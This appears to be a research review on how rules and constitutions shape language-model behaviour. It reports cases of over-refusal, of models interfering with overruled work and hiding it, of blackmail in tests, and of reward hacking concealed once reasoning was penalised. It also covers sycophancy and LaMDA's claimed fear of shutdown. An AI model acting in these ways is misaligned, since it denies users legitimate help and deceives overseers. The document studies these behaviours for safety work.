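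A model could score low on these tests and still have problems elsewhere, so the researchers also used a broader automated assessment that was not part of the training. Training on honeypots did not improve those results, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. This is the most important result for generalisation because it shows that a developer who trains on situations close to the test can get a good score without improving the model's behaviour in other situations.

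The advice data was not entirely independent of the test, though. The researchers first described the behaviour that worried them, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked Claude to find relevant principles in the constitution. The situations in the data were completely different from those in the test, but the researchers had chosen the lessons to address a known failure.

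### Documents about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents discussing the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Some of the stories describe an AI's thoughts as it sets boundaries or stays calm in a difficult conversation. None were specifically about blackmail. After the models then went through general chat training, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents. These rates are higher than those in the table partly because they cover blackmail alone.

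The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained four versions of a smaller model on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, and the versions that started out better stayed ahead. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations also helped, even though the model did not need the tools. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that varied training data makes good behaviour more likely to carry over to new situations.

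Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely in the original test. Haiku 4.5 had trained on the honeypots, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would behave in new situations. Later models did not train on them, but might still recognise a well-known test. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, which introduced the scenarios, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test.

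New scenarios provide a better check. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed recent models in a fictional AI company that was about to remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states. The agent had already objected on welfare grounds, and the project lead had overruled it. Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the original test, blocked or changed the work without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 13. Both told the team each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them.

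Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, partly by testing them on Opus 4.5, so these rates don't measure how often such failures happen in normal use. But they show that good behaviour in one kind of conflict doesn't guarantee it in another. Anthropic also found that newer Claude models took harmful actions "at concerning rates" in a simulated replay of a hacking incident, though substantially less often than an earlier model.

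### When the effect faded

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, reports a largely negative result. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that choose the right action. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that choose the wrong action, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering.

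On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs ranked first and the one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs ranked last, as expected, but the differences were small. In more realistic conversations, these two models usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained without the documents. When the three models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

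Surprisingly, documents about badly behaved AIs sometimes improved behaviour. The researchers suggest that both sets of documents may have made the model pay more attention to AI safety, whatever the fictional AI did. In Anthropic's study, Kutasov and colleagues compared constitutional documents with no documents, so part of the improvement might also come from the subject of the documents rather than the principles in them.

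A team at Google DeepMind had more success with Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. They adapted the method of Li and colleagues, training the model on documents about traits it should have, then on conversations that showed those traits. They then tested it in four situations unlike the training conversations, including the agentic misalignment scenarios and a simulated therapy session with a client who has delusions. The conversations improved the results on all four tests, and the documents improved most of them, often adding to the benefit of the conversations.

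The team succeeded only after weeks of failed attempts. Some early versions lost general abilities, which could also make the safety tests misleading. An agent that can no longer use its tools can't cause harm with them, and it may give a false excuse that looks like a principled refusal. The early versions could list the intended traits but didn't show them in conversation.

Other experiments found a similar gap between what a model says and what it does. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, and models that learn it can start to misbehave in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to stop this spread by using documents to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model defended the belief even in debate, but the training didn't prevent the wider misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found a closer connection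 in Claude, where models that knew the constitution better also did better on the blackmail test. Knowing the document may therefore be necessary for the method to work, but it isn't sufficient.

### Why the results differ

The main studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Documents | Later training | Results in unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A specification | Conversations that follow it | Large improvement |
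| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and stories about good AIs | General chats, then safety tasks in some runs | Large improvement |
| OpenAI | Fictional AIs making good choices | Mathematics, coding and questions, with no safety training | Little consistent effect |
| Google DeepMind | Traits that Gemini should have | Conversations that show them | Improvement on most tests |

Later training is probably the most important difference. OpenAI's researchers deliberately left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Their reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in subjects such as mathematics, where the model had little use for what the documents taught. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded the harmless behaviour that its documents encouraged, so the documents' effect was more likely to persist.

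An experiment by Baines and colleagues supports this explanation. They invented a task in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships and can either follow a charter of fairness rules or choose the cheapest crew. They trained one of Google's open Gemma models on documents about the charter, then on cases where both approaches give the same answer. When the second stage was supervised fine-tuning, the documents made the model 34 percentage points more likely to follow the charter in cases where the approaches conflict. When it was reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. The training cases didn't contradict the charter, so the type of training alone weakened the effect.

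In the same task, a small amount of contrary evidence reversed a model's motive. After training on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed it in 90% of conflicts. When the researchers retrained it with 164 of its 8,192 examples (2%) changed to favour the cheapest crew, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, both versions endorsed the charter about equally often. In a commercial model's training data, 2% of examples could easily conflict with its specification, for instance because users rate flattering answers highly.

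The content of the documents might also matter, but fiction alone can't explain OpenAI's result. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misconduct with only 14 million tokens of stories about fictional AIs, and OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI made its choice. But a specification covers a much wider range of behaviour than fictional dilemmas do, and OpenAI's researchers list knowledge of a specification as an option they didn't test.

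The studies disagree less where their tests are alike. Anthropic's main figure for documents comes from a blackmail test. In OpenAI's blackmail test, the model trained on well-behaved AIs also did better than the one trained on badly behaved AIs. OpenAI's weak results come mostly from tests of other behaviour, such as cheating on impossible coding tasks. Putting Anthropic's documents through OpenAI's training process and running both sets of tests could settle much of the disagreement.

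### The case for judgement

Anthropic's first constitution was a list of separate principles. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the company says that models also need to understand the reasons for such principles. Askell and Carlsmith support this in the new version, *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, by arguing that training a model on even a narrow behaviour often changes its broader understanding of what kind of entity it is.

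One example is the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". A model trained to follow this rule even when it isn't in the user's interest might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and that attitude could affect its behaviour in unrelated situations. Sparrow's rules on medical and legal advice are similar. If the argument is right, a chatbot could follow such a rule perfectly and become worse at handling harms that no rule covers.

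Parts of this argument have good support. The effect of Claude's name suggests that behaviour depends on which character the model is playing. The cheese experiment shows that at least some models can pick up a broad value when they learn a narrow preference. A narrow lesson can also spread too far. Google DeepMind trained a model on reasonable examples of asking for clarification when a question was vague, and it began asking for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?".

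That example doesn't confirm the whole argument, because the model may have learned a habit without any change in how it represents itself. None of these studies trained a model on an unexplained rule like the one about professional help and then looked for self-protective behaviour in other situations. A direct test would train two models on the same rule, one with its reason and one without, and check whether the second was more likely to protect itself, for example by hiding its mistakes.

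The experiments are better evidence that giving reasons helps than that judgement can replace rules. Li and colleagues kept the rules and added reasons to them. Kutasov and colleagues mostly compared answers with more or less ethical reasoning, and never tested a constitution against a list of rules. Kundu and colleagues' earlier finding that specific principles made reward models worse at judging other harms is more relevant to whether judgement can replace rules, but it concerns models that score replies rather than write them.

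Askell and Carlsmith accept that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify, and make a model harder for users to manipulate. They keep a few absolute bans, such as on serious help with biological weapons, for cases where a mistake would do too much harm.

### The case for explicit rules

OpenAI's case for rules rests largely on their usefulness to people. OpenAI says its Model Spec is mainly for human readers, whereas Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude. Users can dispute a written rule, and they can use it to tell whether surprising behaviour is a fault or a deliberate choice.

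OpenAI also argues that greater intelligence won't remove the need for rules. A more intelligent model can solve a mathematics problem without detailed instructions, but intelligence doesn't settle which values should take priority when they conflict. A model also has only the conversation to work from, which rarely describes the user's full situation. A specific rule can then replace many uncertain judgements and make answers to similar requests more consistent.

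The Model Spec is more flexible than Sparrow's list. A few hard rules apply to everyone, but users and developers can override many defaults. For example, the model will generally make fun of a user who asks it to, despite a default against abuse. Sparrow's rule against insults has no such override. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), written in a personal capacity by a member of OpenAI's alignment team, describes the Model Spec as a collection of principles and rules, each with its own level of authority. The essay also argues that models need laws as humans do, "especially if they become smarter".

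Experiments on generalisation can test whether writing down a rule makes a model follow it, though they can't settle the argument about public accountability, which would hold even if judgement produced better behaviour. Baines and colleagues' test gave discouraging results. The documents described all seven clauses of their charter, but the fine-tuning examples covered only five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that hadn't seen the charter. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. When the researchers also removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents, the benefit shrank further.

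A developer who adds a rule to a specification should therefore also add examples of it to the training data. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. This difficulty also applies to values, since the charter's clauses were part of a larger set of principles and the model still failed to apply many of them without examples.

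### Agents and labelled chatbots

These experiments trained models on whole documents or model-written answers, whereas LaMDA's and Sparrow's developers used violation labels, which contain no reasons. In the Claude experiments, examples with the right behaviour but little ethical reasoning reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Labels also show the model what to avoid, so they might work better or worse than such examples, but nobody has compared the two.

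The tests also tend to involve agents that could be replaced or have their goals changed. A chatbot talking to a desperate trader has nothing of its own at stake, and its likely failure is telling the trader what they want to hear. A model that has learned to accept its own replacement calmly hasn't necessarily learned to disappoint a user who wants encouragement.

Google DeepMind's simulated therapy sessions come closest to testing a situation that no rule describes. The client's delusions escalate over many turns, and the model fails if it confirms them. Many such replies would break none of Sparrow's rules, because a therapist who says that the client's fears make perfect sense hasn't insulted anyone or given medical advice. The team's training reduced these failures, but the training conversations showed the intended traits directly. To find out how well written rules alone prepare a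 model for such situations, researchers would need to train one chatbot on Sparrow's labels and another on the same labels plus the reasons for each rule, then test both in similar conversations.

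## Side effects and behaviour in released systems

Training on rules can change behaviour that no rule mentions. After training, Sparrow was more likely to guess when it should have said it didn't know, and its guesses tended to follow stereotypes. Other models began refusing harmless questions, and one from Google took more shortcuts and mentioned them less often. The researchers found these effects by comparing versions of a model that were trained differently. Outsiders can measure how a released chatbot behaves, but they can seldom trace the behaviour to a particular training step.

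### Fair replies that add up to a bias

One of Sparrow's rules forbids stereotypes about groups of people. A model that follows it won't claim that women make poor scientists, but it could still name almost only men when users ask about notable scientists. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* uses this example to explain *distributional harms*, which are visible only across many replies. Thoppilan and colleagues give a similar example, in which LaMDA rarely mentions women as chief executives when it discusses management, though no single reply breaks a rule.

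Violation labels can't capture this kind of harm. A rater who reads a reply about Newton, Darwin and Einstein will correctly mark it as following the rule, and would do the same for a thousand similar replies. Sparrow's reward also scores each reply separately, so it can't depend on what the model has told other users. Developers would have to score large batches of replies together to penalise the pattern.

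Sparrow's developers used three tests to look for stereotypes in its answers. Winogender and Winobias test how a model interprets pronouns, for example whether "she" can refer to the doctor. BBQ consists of short passages followed by questions about people from different groups. Some of the questions are ambiguous because the passage doesn't contain the answer, so the correct answer is "I don't know". A bias score of 1 means that the model's answers always favour the stereotype, −1 that they always go against it, and 0 that the two balance.

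| Measure | Baseline | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Bias on Winogender | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Bias on Winobias, harder sentences | about 0.36 | about 0.36 |
| Bias on ambiguous BBQ questions | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions | 87% | 65% |

On the ambiguous questions, bias rose in 10 of 11 categories, with larger increases for physical appearance, disability and age. The formula for this score is

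bias = (1 − accuracy) × s

where s is the balance between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers when the model names someone. Dividing the published averages gives an s of about 0.38 before training and 0.29 after. In 100 ambiguous questions, the baseline would guess 13 times, with about 9 guesses matching the stereotype and 4 going against it. The trained model would guess 35 times, and the split would be roughly 22 to 13. This is only a rough calculation, because the published figures are rounded averages over several categories. But it suggests that the bias score doubled because the model guessed nearly three times as often, and not because each guess was more biased.

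The developers also attribute much of the increase to the model saying "I don't know" less often. They don't say which part of the training caused that. Raters may have preferred definite answers, and Sparrow's helpfulness rules include one about answering the user's question.

The test conditions were somewhat artificial. Sparrow's usual prompt encourages caution, and with that prompt alone the model declined to answer any of the BBQ questions. The developers therefore showed it five correctly answered examples first. The scores are evidence of a tendency in the model, but they don't measure how often users would have encountered it.

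Training did not significantly change performance on 14,041 general-knowledge questions. Web search improved Sparrow's accuracy for every demographic group in one large trivia dataset, but in another dataset it introduced a link between accuracy and the gender or occupation of the people in the question.

### Refusing harmless questions

In one published conversation, a user asks Sparrow what could be causing a sore eye. Sparrow answers that it isn't a doctor and that its training taught it not to have opinions on political, social or religious issues. The second reason is irrelevant, and the answer is an over-refusal because the rule on medical advice allows general information. When the user rephrases the question, Sparrow lists infections, injuries and allergies. Later it says that the user's symptoms could be an eye infection and recommends seeing a doctor. The participant rated the conversation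 "probably break", so Sparrow may have broken the rule soon after refusing too much.

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) showed in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that too much safety data can cause over-refusal. They fine-tuned small open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 100 to 2,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers, mostly refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 of these safety examples made the models' replies much less harmful. With 2,000, about 9% of the data, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of a set of 50 harmless prompts that included "Where can I shoot a photo?" and questions about killing weeds.

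Scores on general tests of ability hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those tests would have missed the problem. The safety examples probably included few harmless requests with alarming words, so the models would have had few examples from which to learn to distinguish such requests from harmful ones.

Bianchi and colleagues also found the opposite failure. Models trained to refuse harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", obeyed harmful instructions, such as "Write a guide to breaking into a house", more often than models trained to refuse harmful instructions. Refusals spread to harmless prompts that shared a word with harmful ones, but didn't spread reliably to harmful requests with different grammar. Both failures are consistent with models learning partly from surface features of their training prompts, such as wording and grammar.

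The models in that study are now old and were small even for their time, but later work found the same trade-off in larger ones. *OR-Bench*, a test that Cui and colleagues presented in 2025, contains 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Across 32 models, those that rejected more harmful prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of almost 0.9 (1 would mean identical rankings).

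Better training data can weaken this link. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic describe filters trained on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden content. The first version resisted attacks well but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In automated tests, an improved version cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals in a sample of real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

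Few users ask anything that resembles a request for a weapon, so a low average refusal rate in samples of real traffic can hide frequent refusals for the chemistry teachers and security engineers who do. Tests with lookalike prompts (harmless requests that resemble harmful ones) detect those refusals but overstate how often most users are refused.

### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI changed its approach in August 2025 with *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Its earlier models had learned to judge a request and then either answer it fully or refuse. This works poorly when the same question can serve good or bad purposes. For example, the model usually can't tell whether someone who asks how much current will ignite a firework is preparing a display or building a bomb.

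In the new method, training focuses on whether the answer is safe, instead of on what the user intends. The reward for a reply is

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. The table applies the formula to three replies to the firework question, with invented scores.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact electrical specifications | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
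| Bare refusal | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| General safety guidance, no specifications | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

A reply with a safety score near zero gets a low overall score however helpful it is, and a bare refusal scores low because it doesn't help. Sparrow's reranking formula, by contrast, averages over all the rules, so a reply with a serious violation could still score well.

OpenAI used the method to train GPT-5. It compared GPT-5 with its earlier model o3 and ran controlled experiments in which only the safety training differed. In both comparisons, models trained with the new method were safer and more helpful, especially on questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Their remaining failures were also less severe. The controlled experiments are better evidence for the method, because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways.

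The idea of judging answers instead of requests was not entirely new, since Sparrow's raters had already judged what the model wrote.

### When a penalty taught a model to keep quiet

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run in which the model could earn rewards by taking shortcuts. A penalty meant to discourage the shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run didn't produce any released model. Figures for the run appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

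During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the real number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end. The number taken without mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged progress by searching the reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have seen an improvement, even though shortcuts had become more common.

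Google also examined a comparable run in which the system that applied the penalty could not see the model's reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that penalising the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, though it comes from only two runs. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise its models' reasoning. For a similar reason, OpenAI's deliberative alignment hides the chain of thought from the model that assigns rewards during reinforcement learning.

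A rule against stock tips targets replies that could themselves harm the user, so training the model to stop writing them solves the problem. Penalising text is riskier when the text is mainly useful as evidence of something else, such as how the model reached its answer. This can also apply to a model's statements about itself.

### LaMDA and the claim to be a person

Four of Sparrow's rules forbid posing as human, including by claiming feelings or preferences, but LaMDA's list has no such rule. Thoppilan and colleagues present a reply that claims a preference as an example of good behaviour. When a user asks which of several songs it likes most, the tuned model picks one by Guns N' Roses and calls it "so cool and groovy".

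The paper did warn that people might talk to such a system without knowing that it was artificial, or might ascribe a personality to it. It also noted that people tend to apply social expectations to human-like systems even when they know the systems are artificial, and may confide in a chatbot that seems to confide in them.

A public dispute in June 2022 showed how strong this effect could be. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that LaMDA was sentient while testing it for discriminatory language and hate speech. Lemoine took the case to Google's managers, who rejected it, and the company later placed Lemoine on paid leave. Nitasha Tiku reported the story in the *Washington Post* on 11 June, in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*. Lemoine also published an edited transcript in which LaMDA claims to be a person and describes a deep fear of being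 turned off. Google said its ethicists and technologists had reviewed the claims and found that the evidence didn't support them. It dismissed Lemoine in July for breaking its confidentiality policies.

LaMDA's answers depended heavily on how people spoke to it. In the transcript, Lemoine said he assumed LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA agreed. When Tiku asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it said no and described itself as a dialogue agent. Lemoine said it had given the answer it thought Tiku wanted, because she hadn't treated it as a person.

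Google's own tests suggest a simpler explanation. The developers gave LaMDA a single greeting in the voice of Mount Everest, and raters found that 91% of its later messages fitted the role. It told one user that Edmund Hillary was 33 "when he first reached the top of me". It sometimes referred to the mountain in the third person, which Thoppilan and colleagues attribute to training data that mostly shows "people acting as people (and not as mountains)". A model that adopts roles this easily and has learned mostly from human conversation would probably talk about fear and death when someone addresses it as a person. The transcript is therefore very weak evidence that LaMDA had feelings.

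A rule like Sparrow's would probably have made such a transcript less likely, and might have kept some users from being misled. But it wouldn't have helped anyone find out whether the model had feelings. If developers train a model to deny having feelings, its denials mainly reflect that training. Similarly, when the model in Google's run didn't mention shortcuts, that didn't mean it had stopped taking them.

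### Checking models against their own specifications

Audits can test a released model more systematically than a single conversation can. They have become easier since developers began publishing specifications, because auditors no longer have to choose a standard themselves.

*SpecEval* (2025) splits developers' specifications into separate statements and uses a language model to write prompts that test each one. Many of the statements concern qualities such as empathy or optimism, which ordinary safety tests rarely cover. Models from the same developer then judge whether the answers follow the statement. The paper calls this *three-way consistency* because the specification, the answers and the judge all come from one company.

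Suppose a company's specification forbids flattery, its chatbot praises a poor business plan, and another of its models judges the reply a violation. The company can't easily dismiss the result as an outsider's misreading of the rule, because one of its own models has made an error, either in writing the reply or in judging it. The method is less useful when both models make the same errors, because the audit records no violation if the judge also rates the praise as fair.

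*SpecEval* tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 specification statements and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. Because the researchers wrote prompts to test particular statements, that figure doesn't estimate how often models break a specification in ordinary conversations.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested the specifications themselves in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which two reasonable values conflict, such as a company's profits and fairness to its customers. They then gave the scenarios to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and measured how much the answers differed. The models disagreed significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios.

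Disagreement between companies' models could reflect different policies, so disagreement among OpenAI's models, which are all supposed to follow the same Model Spec, is more informative. In scenarios where these models disagreed strongly, frequent violations of the Model Spec were 5 to 13 times as common as elsewhere. Some of the scenarios exposed contradictions in the Model Spec or passages open to several readings, so training a model to follow it more closely wouldn't have solved the problem.

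Three strong models judged whether answers complied with the specification, and their agreement was only 0.42. Sparrow's human raters reached 0.53 on short, specific rules, though the two studies calculated agreement differently. A low compliance score can therefore be due to the model, the specification or the judge, and auditors have to read individual cases to find out which.

### Why the cause is hard to see from outside

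Even if auditors are sure that a model has broken its specification, they usually can't say why. A chatbot that flatters users despite a rule against it may have learned this from web text, from agreeable examples in fine-tuning, or from raters who preferred flattering answers.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed poor decisions, although OpenAI's written rules for its models, the Model Spec, already prohibited sycophancy. Users noticed within days and OpenAI withdrew the update, but outsiders could only guess at the cause.

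OpenAI's later explanation relied on information that only the company had. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. This was still a judgement about the likely cause, since the company didn't publish an experiment removing the changes one at a time.

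Sparrow's bias results show how much easier it is to find the cause of a side effect with access to the model during training. DeepMind gave the same questions to the model before and after reinforcement learning, which ruled out pre-training as the source of the rise in the bias score. Its published accuracy figures showed that most of the rise came from extra guessing. An outsider with only the finished chatbot could have measured the score of 0.10, but wouldn't have known that it was 0.05 before reinforcement learning.

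Open models partly solve this problem. Bianchi and colleagues could trace over-refusal to the amount of safety data because they trained the models themselves and varied only that amount. Outsiders could do something similar for commercial chatbots if developers gave them the versions saved between training stages and a record of what each stage added.
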